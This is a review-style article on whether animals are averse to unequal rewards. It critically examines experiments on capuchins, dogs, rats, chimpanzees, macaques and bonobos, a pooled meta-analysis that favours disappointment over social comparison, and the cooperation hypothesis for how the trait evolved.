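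Neither group responded to unequal rewards. Because the dogs did not respond even when the experimenter was visible, the experiment could not show whether removing the experimenter removes the response. But the result does suggest that the response depends heavily on the task. Eight of the ten pairs that worked with the visible experimenter had earlier taken part in the 2016 paw experiment, where the dogs as a group did respond. The two experiments therefore differed more in their procedure than in their dogs, although the earlier sessions may have accustomed these pairs to unequal rewards.

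Brucks and colleagues suggested that giving each dog its own bowls had removed an element of competition, or that food from a sliding bowl seems less like part of a joint activity than food from a hand. McGetrick, Ausserwöger and colleagues (2019) found evidence against the competition explanation in *A Shared Food Source Is Not Necessary to Elicit Inequity Aversion*. They gave the two dogs separate food sources in the paw task, and the dogs still responded to inequity.

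### Social comparison or extinction?

Animals gradually stop doing things that no longer earn a reward, which psychologists call *extinction*. The no-reward control should account for this, because a dog that works alone without a reward goes through extinction too. If the dog working alone keeps going longer than an unrewarded dog beside a rewarded partner, the partner seems to cause the difference.

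This reasoning works only if the two conditions were otherwise alike, but they were not. To match the movement of food in the other conditions, the experimenter picked up a piece of bread, moved it towards the partner's empty place and put it back in the bowl. The dog might have taken this as a sign that it could still get the bread, and so kept trying.

McGetrick, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs' responses in inequity paradigms*, tested this idea with 20 pet dogs. They replaced the partner with a cardboard box that had a hole in it. In the new condition, the subject gave its paw without getting a reward, and the experimenter dropped a treat into the box each time. The food went out of reach, as it does when a partner eats it, but no other dog got it.

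The full sample showed no sign of inequity aversion. Going unrewarded had much the same effect on when the dogs stopped whether they sat beside a dog, a box or an empty space (p = 0.66). The researchers then looked only at the ten dogs that had given their paw fewer times beside a rewarded dog than beside an empty space. These ten behaved about the same beside the box as beside the dog (p = 0.51), and they gave up sooner beside the box than beside the empty space (p = 0.008).

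The result for the empty space is weaker than its p-value suggests. The researchers selected dogs with high counts beside the empty space, and some of those counts would have been high by luck. The empty-space counts would therefore probably exceed the box counts somewhat even if the box and the empty space had the same effect. The comparison between the box and the dog is more informative. The selection favoured low counts beside the dog, which should have made a difference easier to find, yet none appeared. Ten dogs are too few to rule out a small difference, but a pilot study with 16 other dogs found no difference either.

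Controls that test a dog alone without reward, like those from 2009, therefore don't separate social comparison from extinction. A dog may give up faster when it sees the food go elsewhere, whether to a partner or into a box.

In a second experiment, with 14 dogs, Range and colleagues used another control, in which the partner was present but neither dog was rewarded. When only the partner got bread, the subjects needed more commands and showed more signs of stress, but did not stop significantly sooner (p = 0.08). In 2019 Romero and colleagues, also with 14 dogs, did find a significant difference. McGetrick and colleagues treat both results as evidence that dogs are inequity averse after all. But in Range's control the experimenter picked up a treat each time the dog gave its paw and put it back in the bowl, so the doubt about the solo control applies to this one too.

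McAuliffe's experiment has the most complete set of controls. The partner could be present or absent, and in either case the experimenter could put food on the partner's plate or leave it empty. She tested 72 dogs and 11 dingoes. Dingoes are closely related to dogs and hunt together, and biologists don't regard them as domesticated. The animals needed no special training. The experimenter stood at a clear barrier with a plate on each side and called the animals. The subject found food on its plate for 15 rounds and then nothing for 15 more. If inequity bothered the animals, they should have given up soonest when a partner was present and getting food.

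Neither dogs nor dingoes differed systematically between conditions in how often they refused to approach, how long they took, or how often they looked at the people. McAuliffe used a partner the subject didn't know, and walking to a plate takes little effort, so the task may not have been suited to provoking a response. But a response that appears when dogs give a paw beside a housemate, and disappears when they press a buzzer for bowls of food or walk to a plate, looks less like a general dislike of inequity. Most of the supporting evidence also comes from one group. Range co-authored four of the five successful repeats of the 2009 finding that McGetrick and colleagues list.

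A choice between two divisions of food would avoid the problem of extinction, because the subject gets fed either way, but attempts with dogs have not worked well. In 2012 Horowitz let dogs choose between a trainer who had given both dogs one piece of food and a trainer who had given the subject one piece and its partner three. The dogs preferred the trainer who had favoured their partner, probably because that trainer had more food. *Inequity aversion in social species*, Oberließen's 2019 dissertation, describes a touchscreen version in which neither wolves nor dogs preferred equal outcomes. The animals seem to have kept choosing the option they had come to prefer in training without understanding that the rewards had changed, so the result is little evidence for or against inequity aversion.

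### A choice task for rats

The same dissertation contains a more successful choice experiment, which Oberließen (also spelled Oberliessen) and five colleagues first published in 2016. They adapted the drawer task that Fletcher had used with capuchins.

Two T-shaped mazes faced each other, with a clear, perforated wall between each end compartment and the one opposite. One rat, the chooser, entered either of its two compartments, and the experimenter then let its partner into the compartment opposite. The chooser got one sugar pellet after the same delay on either side. The partner got one pellet on one side and three on the other.

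The payoffs are the same as in Fletcher's experiment, so the Fehr–Schmidt formula again gives a value of 1 for the equal side and 1 − 2α for the unequal side. A rat with any α above zero should therefore choose the equal side. Henrich's objection does not apply, because the rat's choice does reduce the inequality. A selfish rat would have no reason to prefer either side and should choose each about half the time.

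Nineteen male rats completed the experiment. Each had 12 daily sessions with a live partner and 12 with a toy rat as the non-social control. In the first eight trials of each session, the experimenter opened only one door at a time so that the rat could learn what each side delivered. The rat then made 20 free choices. The equal side varied from session to session, so the rats had to keep relearning it, which probably pulled their choices towards 50%.

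| | Equal choices with a live partner | Equal choices with a toy |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 rats | 51.9% | 45.6% |
| 9 rats classed as inequity averse | 56.2% | 42.0% |
| 10 rats classed as neutral | 48.1% | 48.8% |

Rats made about one more equal choice in a session of 20 with a partner than with a toy. The difference was fairly consistent across rats (p < 0.01), and its average was about 0.7 times its standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call a medium to large effect.

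But with a live partner, the rats as a group did not choose equality significantly more often than chance (p = 0.19). They showed a clear preference only with the toy, when they chose the side with three pellets more than half the time. The live partner therefore removed a preference for the unequal side, which is weaker evidence of inequity aversion than a preference for equality would have been.

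Oberließen suggests that the rats had come to like the sound or smell of pellets arriving next door because they associated it with eating. If the two extra pellets add an appeal of s, the unequal side is worth 1 + s beside a toy and 1 + s − 2α beside a rat. When 2α equals s, the two effects cancel and the rat chooses at random beside another rat. On this account, the rats did dislike getting less than a partner.

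Attraction to visible food could also explain the results, without any such dislike. A toy does not eat, so its pellets stayed in view for longer than a live partner's did. Rats drawn to visible food would favour the three-pellet side beside a toy and lose interest in it when a partner quickly ate the pellets. Oberließen argues that frustration about food out of reach cannot explain the results, since it should have driven the rats away from the toy's larger pile. That is right, but it does not rule out attraction to the pile. Removing the toy's pellets as fast as a rat eats them could test this.

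Individual results do suggest that the live partner mattered to some rats. The researchers shuffled the session labels to estimate how large a difference between partner and toy could arise by chance. Nine rats exceeded the resulting threshold, when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. But the 56.2% in the table probably overstates how strongly these nine preferred equality, because the researchers selected them for having a large difference.

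Dominant rats showed a stronger effect. The researchers identified them by putting pairs of cage mates in an open arena and measuring how much each explored the other, which they took as a sign of dominance. The five dominant rats chose equality about 30% more often with a partner than with a toy, compared with 9% for the other fourteen. None of them had shared a cage with its partner in the maze, so the result concerns a rat's general tendency toward dominance rather than its rank relative to that partner.

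Dominant rats get first access when food is short, so they may be less willing to let another rat have more. That sounds more like competition than fairness. As with Fletcher's capuchins, a rat that wanted to keep its partner's share small would make the same choices as one that disliked inequity.

Other results from the same laboratory count against pure competition. In a related maze, rats preferred a side that fed both animals to one that fed only themselves, whereas a purely competitive rat would have left its partner with nothing. Rats that would rather give a partner one pellet than none, and one rather than three, would appear to value equality. But the laboratory tested these choices in separate experiments, so it is unclear whether any one rat has both preferences. Rats might also avoid the three-pellet side because they want contact with their partner through the wall, and a partner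 with three pellets spends longer eating.

As in Fletcher's experiment, the chooser lost no food by choosing the equal option, so the result cannot show that a rat would give up food to avoid getting less than another rat.

### Rats that watch another rat being stroked

A later study used human attention instead of food. Okabe, Takayanagi and colleagues (2023), in *Novel 31-kHz calls emitted by female Lewis rats during social isolation*, regularly stroked and tickled 12 young female rats until the rats preferred the familiar experimenter's hand to a stranger's. They then recorded the rats' calls, which are too high for people to hear. Rats tend to call at around 50 kilohertz (kHz) in pleasant situations and at around 22 kHz in danger.

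The rats showed what looks something like jealousy. They made short calls at about 31 kHz when they watched the familiar experimenter sit in front of the cage and stroke another rat, and fewer when the experimenter just sat there. Eight rats without the history of being stroked called much less in the same situation.

However, the stroked rats also made 31-kHz calls when they were alone in a clean cage. They called less when a familiar person was present, unless that person was busy with another rat. The calls may therefore express a lack of company or attention rather than a comparison with the rat receiving attention. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed a condition in which the experimenter was busy with an object instead of a rat.

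Okabe and colleagues also found no significant difference in calls when a stranger did the stroking instead of the familiar experimenter. This is hard to reconcile with jealousy, which should depend on who is giving the attention. Blocking the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonds, made no difference to the calls either. The rats could not change the situation, so the calls are at most evidence of distress about unequal treatment, not of what a rat would do to prevent it.

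### Refusing food, stopping work and choosing a side

Researchers have described capuchins, dogs and rats all as inequity averse, but on the basis of quite different behaviour.

| | Capuchins exchanging tokens | Dogs giving a paw | Rats in the double maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Keeps the token or refuses the food | Stops obeying the command | Enters the equal compartment |
| What the animal gives up | Cucumber | Nothing but effort saved | Nothing |
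| Effect on the partner's food | None | None in that round | One pellet instead of three |
| Main rival explanation | Disappointment at a visible grape | Extinction | Attraction to uneaten pellets, or competition |

These behaviours may not reflect a single trait. A monkey that refuses cucumber must react strongly enough to give up food, whereas a dog that stops giving its paw may only have learned that there is nothing to gain. A rat in the maze has to learn how its choice affects what its neighbour gets, but it need not be upset.

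The species behave differently on tasks similar enough to compare. Some capuchins stopped working when a neighbour got better food, while most dogs carried on. Fletcher's capuchins favoured equality when they had a partner, whereas the rats chose at random with a partner and favoured the unequal side when paired with a toy. Procedure may explain some of these differences, but they still make it risky to treat the three species as examples of the same phenomenon.

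A better test would put the same animals through several tasks. If one trait underlies both behaviors, the dogs that stop soonest beside a rewarded partner should also be the ones that choose equal divisions when they can. The closest existing test used eight pairs of dogs that did both the paw task and the buzzer task with a visible experimenter. As a group, the dogs responded to inequity in the paw experiment but not in the buzzer experiment, even though both measured how soon a dog stops working.

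## Unfairness or disappointment, 2017 to 2025

When a capuchin throws back its cucumber, its partner usually has a grape, the capuchin can see a grape, and a person who could have given it that grape has not done so. Since 2017, researchers have tried to separate these possible causes by replacing the person with a machine and by pooling the raw data from earlier studies. Disappointment explains most of the results better than unfairness does, although bonobos may be an exception.

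### Three explanations of a refusal

Inequity aversion requires *social comparison*, meaning that the animal refuses because its partner is getting more. Under the *disappointment hypothesis*, the animal refuses because it saw or expected a better reward, regardless of who received it.

The older of two disappointment explanations, *food disappointment*, concerns only the food, as in Wynne's objection to the 2003 capuchin experiment. In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) proposed *social disappointment*, in which the animal reacts to the person who could have treated it better.

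Social disappointment requires only a comparison between what the experimenter did and what the experimenter could have done. Social comparison demands more because, as Ritov and colleagues point out, an animal that objects to a partner's better treatment must track what both of them receive, compare the two, and work out that the experimenter could have treated them alike. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology (2017), Engelmann called expectations about how a social partner will behave an important step towards a human moral sense, so the social disappointment hypothesis does not reduce refusals to appetite.

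The three explanations predict different results in an experiment where the subject always gets the worse food and can always see the better food. The researchers vary whether a person or a machine hands out the food, and whether a partner is there to receive the better portion.

| Explanation | Person, partner | Person, no partner | Machine, partner | Machine, no partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social comparison | More refusals | Fewer | More refusals | Fewer |
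| Food disappointment | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Social disappointment | More refusals | More refusals | Fewer | Fewer |

The design can provide stronger evidence against social comparison than for it. Refusals may rise when a partner is present because a neighbour eating a grape draws attention to the grape. If refusals don't rise, social comparison is unlikely to explain them.

### Chimpanzees, a person and a machine

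Engelmann and colleagues ran this experiment with nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. When a chimpanzee took a tool out of an apparatus, two pieces of food dropped, one onto a table and the other into a trap, out of reach. Putting the tool back gave the chimpanzee access to the food on the table. The subject always got the less preferred food, and the preferred food always went to the partner or to the partner's empty room.

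In the human condition, an experimenter placed the food. In the machine condition, the platforms tipped by themselves while the experimenter stayed outside the room. Each chimpanzee took part in only one of these conditions, both with and without a partner, over four sessions of 24 trials.

The chimpanzees refused to return the tool in 26.1% of trials with the person and 2.4% with the machine. With the person, they refused more often when they were alone than when a partner was eating the better food (p < 0.001), while with the machine the partner made no difference (p = 0.84).

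Food disappointment also explained the results poorly. The chimpanzees could see the preferred food in all four conditions and had all received it in training shortly before the test, so disappointment should have made them refuse about equally often in each condition.

The machine condition is the most direct test of social comparison, because it removes the person but keeps the neighbour who gets a better reward. Refusals in this condition were close to zero, so there was plenty of room for them to increase, but having a partner did not increase them.

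It is less clear why the chimpanzees refused food from the person. They may have been trying to change the experimenter's behavior, and seen no point in trying this on a machine. Engelmann and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the refusals, because the chimpanzees rarely protested actively. They threw the tool out of the room in only 1.6% of trials and almost never begged. Mostly they dropped the tool or took it to a corner. This is some evidence against bargaining, but a chimpanzee could also bargain quietly by withholding its work. Both accounts concern the person and not the partner, so neither supports the social comparison explanation.

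The chimpanzees could also reject the distributor's offer without losing food, by putting the tool into a second apparatus that held the same less preferred food. They did not do this significantly more often when the distributor was a person than when it was a machine. That is odd if they wanted to reject the person's offer, since they gave up food when they refused without using the second apparatus.

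The comparison between person and machine is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because different chimpanzees were tested with each. With nine chimpanzees split into two groups, one or two habitual refusers in the group tested with a person could account for much of the gap. The partner result does not have this problem, since every chimpanzee was tested both with and without a partner.

### The same test with macaques

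*Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 12 long-tailed macaques in Göttingen. The monkeys pulled a lever, and a conveyor belt brought them food. A person put the food on the belt for seven monkeys, and a rotating container dropped it for the other five.

When a person distributed the food, the median monkey refused 16.7% of it in a session with a partner present and 25% when alone. When a machine did, the figures were 0% and 4.2%. The macaques, like the chimpanzees, refused more from a person and, if anything, refused less beside a well-fed partner. The distributor had a significant effect (p = 0.003) in a model that assumed the effect was the same with and without a partner. A model that allowed the effect to differ gave weak evidence that it did (p = 0.075), which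 makes its size less certain.

Titchener and colleagues added a condition that the chimpanzee study lacked, in which the partner got the same poor food as the subject. The ten monkeys still available rarely refused food, whether a person or a machine gave it to them. Social comparison predicts this result because there was no inequality, but social disappointment does not, because the better food was still on display and the person was not offering it.

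Titchener and colleagues suggest that the monkeys did not see the better food as an option because the person never reached for it. That may be right, but it makes social disappointment harder to test, since it is no longer enough that the person could have given something better. The condition also came last, so the monkeys may have got used to the poor food by then. Titchener and colleagues conclude that more than one cause was involved.

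The partner's presence may be one of these causes. The monkeys took a median of 2.26 seconds to pull the lever with a partner there and 3.4 seconds alone, perhaps because of competition or because seeing another monkey eat made them want to eat. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello had found in 2006 that apes, too, refused less food beside a partner who got better food than when alone. A partner's presence could therefore hide a response to inequity when researchers compare trials with and without a partner, as with the capuchins in Rome. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the partner there throughout and handling the better food equally often in each condition, so that only the partner's reward changes.

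The macaque data also show that other factors can easily change the results of a small study. Monkeys that began with a partner refused a median of 16.7% of the time, while those that began alone refused 0% (p = 0.001). This difference is about as large as the one between the person and the machine.

### Pooling 23 studies

Ritov and colleagues tried to overcome the problem of small samples by pooling data across studies. They asked the researchers behind 30 eligible publications for their trial-by-trial records and analysed these together, whereas an ordinary meta-analysis averages published summary results. The final dataset has 23 studies, 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. Twenty of the studies used token exchange.

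They counted a trial as a refusal if the animal did not do the task or did not take the reward. They gave each trial two labels. The first recorded whether a partner was treated better, either by getting a better reward or the same reward for less effort. The second recorded whether a person handling a better reward than the animal's own, or a partner eating one, drew the animal's attention to it.

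| Example of a trial | Partner treated better? | Better reward presented? |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals get cucumber, and nobody handles a grape | No | No |
| The experimenter holds up a grape, then gives both animals cucumber | No | Yes |
| A grape goes into an empty cage | No | Yes |
| The partner gets a grape | Yes | Yes |

The second and third kinds of trial matter most because they produce disappointment without inequity. If animals refuse as often in these trials as when a partner gets the grape, the partner's grape has no additional effect on refusals.

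#### The three models

Each model estimates how much one of these labels changes the odds of a refusal, which are the chance of refusing divided by the chance of accepting. In simplified form:

log(odds of refusal) = a + b · C

Here C is 1 if the trial has the label and 0 if not, the parameter a sets the baseline rate of refusal, and b measures the effect of the label. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. The models let both a and b vary between species, studies and individual animals, so that a strong response in a few monkeys is not mistaken for a general tendency.

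The table converts the estimates for all species into odds ratios.

| Model | Comparison | Animals | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partner treated better, against all other trials | 302 | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) | 0.09 |
| 2 | Better reward presented, against not presented | 302 | 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60) | 0.03 |
| 3 | Partner treated better, against better reward presented without inequity | 244 | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.41) | 0.99 |

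An animal that normally refuses 10% of the time would refuse about 13% of the time with an odds ratio of 1.29, and about 16% with an odds ratio of 1.67.

In Model 1, animals refused slightly more when a partner was better treated, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). On its own, this is weak evidence against inequity aversion, since the estimate is positive and the p-value is not far from the usual threshold. In Model 2, animals refused significantly more when a better reward was presented. This result can't separate unfairness from disappointment either, because the trials with a better reward include those in which a partner received it.

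Model 3 separates unfairness from disappointment by using only trials in which a better reward was presented, from the 17 studies that presented one both with and without inequity. The estimated effect of a better-treated partner was about zero, but the interval allows a modest effect in either direction. An animal that otherwise refuses 10% of the time might refuse between 7% and 14% of the time when its partner is treated better. Ritov and colleagues registered only Model 1 in advance and describe the other two as exploratory.

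#### Chimpanzees and capuchins

The results are less clear for the two species researchers have tested most. For the 81 chimpanzees, the estimated effect of a better-treated partner was slightly below zero. The six studies' findings look like random variation around no effect. One study reported inequity aversion, one found it only in males, one found it only in females, and three did not find it.

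For the 43 capuchins, having a better-treated partner raised the odds of refusal by an estimated 45%, with an interval from a 25% fall to a 166% rise. The capuchin version of Model 3, with only 30 monkeys from three studies, gave an estimate of 39%, again with a wide interval. These data do not establish inequity aversion in capuchins, but they are too limited to rule out a meaningful effect. The disappointment effect was not statistically significant in capuchins or chimpanzees either.

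### Limits of the pooled result

The meta-analysis by Ritov and colleagues does not test the findings on dogs or rats, because it includes only tasks in which the animal accepts or refuses a single offer. McGetrick and Range argue in *Inequity aversion in dogs* that social disappointment alone cannot explain the dogs' behaviour, but they rely on the solo control that the cardboard-box experiment later cast doubt on.

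The dataset also excluded experiments in which animals work together, where we would most expect to find inequity aversion if it evolved to protect cooperation. In *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, monkeys that had cooperated showed more stress and aggression when a partner got a larger reward than when both got the same, although their own reward was the same size in each case. Accept/reject tasks cannot provide this kind of evidence for social comparison. However, the larger reward was visible beforehand, so the monkeys might have been expecting it for themselves.

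Ritov and colleagues did not obtain records from seven eligible studies, but only one of those had reported inequity aversion, so including their data would probably not have reversed the result. Ritov and colleagues also had no information on what each animal had received before its test, so they could not examine whether animals were frustrated at getting less than before.

A null result averaged over many species does not show that every species lacks inequity aversion. Ritov and colleagues accept this, but reply that the leading theory predicts the trait in cooperative species generally, not in an arbitrary few. They found no significant effect even when they looked only at species with earlier positive reports, all of which cooperate. This is a fair objection to the theory, but a weaker one to the claim that one or two species have the trait.

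Defenders of inequity aversion can also point to details of the procedure, such as how hungry the animals are, how different the rewards are, or whether the animals sit side by side. Ritov and colleagues answer that hunger and the difference in rewards should affect disappointment too, yet disappointment showed up in the pooled data. Their answer does not address seating or the relationship between the two animals. In Neuroscience News' *Do Animals Really Understand Fairness?*, Ritov says that any effect is "very weak and might show up in very specific settings", which is more cautious than the title of the meta-analysis.

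The task is unlikely to fully explain the null result, because humans in equivalent experiments respond to social comparison beyond their response to disappointment. Chimpanzees have also failed to show inequity aversion in other kinds of tasks. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2017) found that children treated unequal divisions differently when another child was involved, while nine chimpanzees tried to get as much as they could for themselves in both social and non-social conditions.

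### Responses since the meta-analysis

Later papers seem mostly to have added evidence rather than disputed the statistics. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, a 2025 capuchin study, contrasts inequity aversion with reciprocity. Repeated experiments have confirmed that capuchins reciprocate food sharing, whereas their responses to inequity vary with apparently minor details of the experiment or the housing. The comparison is useful because small samples and laboratory quirks affect both lines of research, yet only the reciprocity research has produced consistent results.

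In September 2026, Petrova reported in *Обезьяны проигнорировали единичные случаи несправедливости* that monkeys ignored isolated cases of unfairness and accepted a less tasty treat than a companion's. This fits the null result from the pooled data, but monkeys might still object to repeated unfairness.

Ritov and Engelmann have developed the idea of social expectations, which are expectations about how a particular partner should behave. In *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025) propose that these came first and turned into expectations of fairness in the human lineage. If so, apes might have the expectations from which fairness developed without caring about equality.

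A study of theft gives this some support. Chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda could pull a rope to take a tray of pineapple from another chimpanzee eating from it. They did so 61% of the time when the victim was a friend and 70% of the time otherwise, according to Primatology.net's *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026). Agencia SINC's *Los chimpancés roban menos comida a sus amigos que al resto* adds that the chimpanzees seemed to expect special treatment from their closest companions. But going easier on friends is nearly the opposite of treating everyone equally, and the difference in theft rates was small.

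### Bonobos as a possible exception

In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) report the most important new evidence for inequity aversion. They tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo, first with tokens and then with the apparatus from the chimpanzee study.

#### Tokens

The token experiment repeated a 2009 study in which Bräuer, Call and Tomasello tested bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans and found no inequity aversion in the three species taken together. Bonobos handed back a plastic tube in exchange for a piece of carrot or apple, while a partner got either the same food or a grape. Both foods were in open buckets throughout, so the grapes were equally visible in both conditions.

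Radovanović and colleagues combined their results with the 2009 bonobo data, giving nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would exchange its token were 3.25 times as high when the partner got the same food as when the partner got a grape. Bonobos refused in only 57 of the 1,138 trials in the new experiment, so this large ratio reflects a small change in behaviour. For example, a bonobo that refused 3% of the time when the partner got the same food would refuse about 9% of the time when the partner got a grape.

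The effect appeared in the old and new data separately, and it remained when the researchers removed any one pair of animals. But their model allowed individual bonobos to differ only in how often they refused overall, not in how strongly they reacted to unequal rewards. This overstates how much nine animals can show about bonobos in general. Ritov and colleagues, whose dataset includes five bonobos from 2009, did allow the strength of that reaction to differ between animals.

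The experiment also could not rule out disappointment as the reason for the refusals. The experimenter picked up a grape only in the unequal condition, which might have raised the subject's hopes or turned it against the experimenter. One result does suggest that the partner mattered. Bonobos refused unequal rewards less often when the partner was one they groomed a lot, and it is hard to see why friendship with the partner would reduce disappointment in the experimenter. Radovanović and colleagues warn that this finding was unstable and that the study had only about a 28% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

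#### The machine test

The second experiment was designed to distinguish between these explanations. It followed Engelmann's procedure, with three bonobos assigned to a person and three to a machine. The subject always got the worse food, as the chimpanzees had.

| | Person, partner | Person, no partner | Machine, partner | Machine, no partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 chimpanzees | Some refusals | Most refusals | Almost none | Almost none |
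| 12 long-tailed macaques | 16.7% | 25% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 6 bonobos | Few | Few | Most refusals | Few |

The bonobos refused most when a machine gave the better food to a partner. They refused significantly less in each of the other three conditions, including the one with a machine and no partner (p = 0.002). Social disappointment cannot explain this, since there was no person to be disappointed in. Simple disappointment with the food cannot explain it either, since that would predict the same refusal rate in all four conditions.

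Yet when a person handed out the food, the bonobos did not refuse more often with a partner present. Inequity aversion predicts more refusals, because the bonobo was just as badly off compared with its partner. The result is also puzzling because a person distributed the food in the token experiment too, and there the bonobos did respond to unequal rewards. Radovanović and colleagues therefore call the second experiment only partly consistent with inequity aversion. They say they have no plausible explanation, but speculate that bonobos may be more willing to accept what people decide to give them.

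The order of testing was also a problem, because all three bonobos in the machine group had their partner sessions before the repeated sessions without a partner. The researchers repeated those sessions because the food had not dropped on the empty side in the original ones, so the subject could not see which piece the absent partner would have got. The faulty sessions had given very similar results, and refusals tended to rise over the sessions, which should have worked against the pattern they found. The order probably did not create the effect, but with three animals it is difficult to be sure.

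The bonobo results are better evidence for social comparison than the chimpanzee or macaque machine tests, but they depend on how three individuals behaved beside a machine. Radovanović and colleagues suggest having a person prepare the food and leave before the bonobo receives it, which would show whether the person's presence was reducing refusals. They also suggest letting pairs cooperate directly, or giving subjects a way to improve their position, since a bonobo that knows refusing is useless may not bother to refuse.

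## Shared ancestry or separate evolution

Closely related species often react differently to unequal rewards. Some capuchins have refused them, while squirrel monkeys, which belong to the same family, generally have not. According to Sarah Brosnan's cooperation hypothesis, inequity aversion evolves in species whose members cooperate with animals other than relatives and mates, and can switch partners. If so, these differences reflect how the animals live rather than their descent, and the trait probably evolved more than once. Some of the evidence fits this hypothesis, but depending on which studies one trusts, the evidence also fits inheritance from a common ancestor or a purely human origin.

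### The cooperation hypothesis

Brosnan and de Waal start from the premise that natural selection favours animals that do better than their competitors, so gaining something is not always enough. An animal with a greedy hunting partner may eat after every hunt and still fall behind rivals with fairer partners. An animal that gets upset when it receives less than its partner will leave, and even a new partner chosen at random may treat it better.

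Suppose two animals catch 10 units of meat on each hunt, and one of them always gets 3. If other partners would leave it 5 on average, switching gains it 2 per hunt. Over n more hunts, it ends up with more meat by leaving if 2n is greater than c, the amount it loses by searching for a new partner. Giving up food today can therefore bring the animal more food later, but only if it will hunt often enough and can find another partner.

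The animal could make this decision without looking at its partner's share, by comparing its 3 units with the 5 it usually gets and leaving when its own share is low. Watching the partner would help it tell a greedy partner from a poor catch, because 3 units is a fair share of a catch of 6. The hypothesis therefore gives social comparison a purpose, but an animal that only compared its share with what it usually gets could make many of the same decisions.

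Brosnan and de Waal propose that some species later also came to dislike getting more than a partner, since a dissatisfied partner may leave. This takes self-control and some ability to anticipate the partner's reaction, so they expect it to be rare. Their only animal evidence comes from chimpanzees. In a 2010 study, chimpanzees refused a preferred food more often when their partner got a worse one. In a version of the ultimatum game, they chose an equal split more often when they needed their partner's agreement. But no partner there ever refused an offer, so proposing an unequal split carried little risk.

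The hypothesis also predicts that inequality should disrupt cooperation. Capuchins are less willing to pull in a tray together when the food lies in one clump that a dominant partner could grab. Self-interest alone could explain this, because a monkey that expects to get nothing has no reason to pull. In a coordination game, one capuchin got four rewards and its partner got two if both chose to cooperate. They kept cooperating for Cheerios but cooperated less for flavoured pellets. They also became less willing to play at all, so they may not have wanted the pellets. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that few studies have tested whether inequity affects cooperation between the two animals that receive the rewards. In a token exchange, each animal cooperates only with the experimenter.

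### Relatives that live differently

If animals inherited inequity aversion from a common ancestor, close relatives should usually share it, regardless of how they live. If cooperation produced it, close relatives that differ in how much they cooperate should also differ in inequity aversion, and distant relatives that both cooperate should share it.

*A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* (Brosnan, 2023) draws on two comparisons between related species. Capuchins share food and support one another in fights, while squirrel monkeys cooperate much less, even though they live in larger groups and in some of the same places. Chimpanzees hunt together and form coalitions, while orangutans and gorillas, which also have large brains, show less evidence of cooperation. In both comparisons, the more cooperative species is the one reported to show inequity aversion, which suggests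 that neither group living nor intelligence is enough to produce it.

With only two comparisons, the more cooperative relative would be the responsive one in both about a quarter of the time even if cooperation had nothing to do with the trait. Capuchins and chimpanzees also helped inspire the hypothesis, so they are not an independent test of it.

The gorilla and orangutan results count against all great apes having inherited inequity aversion from a common ancestor. Brosnan argues that they rule out inheritance within the great apes. But humans, chimpanzees and bonobos are more closely related to one another than to gorillas or orangutans. If inequity aversion arose once in their common ancestor, after the gorilla lineage had branched off, the results would be the same.

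A species that has lost a trait can also look like one that never had it. Perhaps early primates disliked inequity, and the lineages that stopped cooperating lost the dislike because refusing food no longer benefited them. We would then find the trait in cooperative species, as the hypothesis predicts, even though it had evolved only once. A match between cooperation and inequity aversion is therefore better evidence for what maintains the trait than for how many times it evolved.

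### Evidence from other primates and birds

The table lists the accept/reject results that Ritov and colleagues collected for their meta-analysis, alongside how researchers have described each species' social life.

| Species | Animals in each study | Inequity response reported? | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orangutans | 4; 5 | No; no | Little with non-kin |
| Gorillas | 8 | No | Less than chimpanzees |
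| Squirrel monkeys | 14; 24 | No; no | Limited |
| Owl monkeys | 8 | No | Pairs raise young together |
| Marmosets | 10; 6 | No; yes | Family groups raise young together |
| Rhesus macaques | 20 | Yes | Alliances with kin and non-kin |
| Long-tailed macaques | 15; 12 | Only with moderate effort; no | Alliances with kin and non-kin |
| Kea | 4 | No | None confirmed in the wild |
| Crows and ravens | 6 and 4 | Yes | Researchers call them cooperative |

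Macaques fit the hypothesis only loosely. The rhesus study found inequity aversion, but in one of the two experiments with long-tailed macaques, the monkeys responded to inequity only when the work was moderately hard. In the other, their refusals depended more on whether a person or a machine handed out the food than on inequity.

The squirrel monkey result may depend on how researchers tested the monkeys. Female Bolivian squirrel monkeys cooperate more than other squirrel monkeys, and a 2022 study that tested them in a group rather than in pairs found signs that they were sensitive to inequity. Brosnan takes this as a reason to compare cooperation at a finer level than the species. This may be right, but finer comparisons also give the hypothesis more ways to fit the data.

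#### Species that raise young in pairs

Marmosets and owl monkeys at first contradicted the hypothesis. Marmosets are among the most cooperative primates, and *Different Responses to Reward Comparisons by Three Primate Species* (Freeman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2013) notes that marmosets and tamarins are more likely than many other primates to give food to their breeding partners. Brosnan originally predicted that animals that raise young together would react to inequity, but most studies have found that they do not.

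She now explains this by how much an animal would lose by leaving its partner. A parent that cannot raise its young alone should not abandon its mate over an unequal reward. In terms of the earlier example, c is so large that 2n never exceeds it. The explanation is reasonable, but it came after the prediction had failed, so it needs new evidence.

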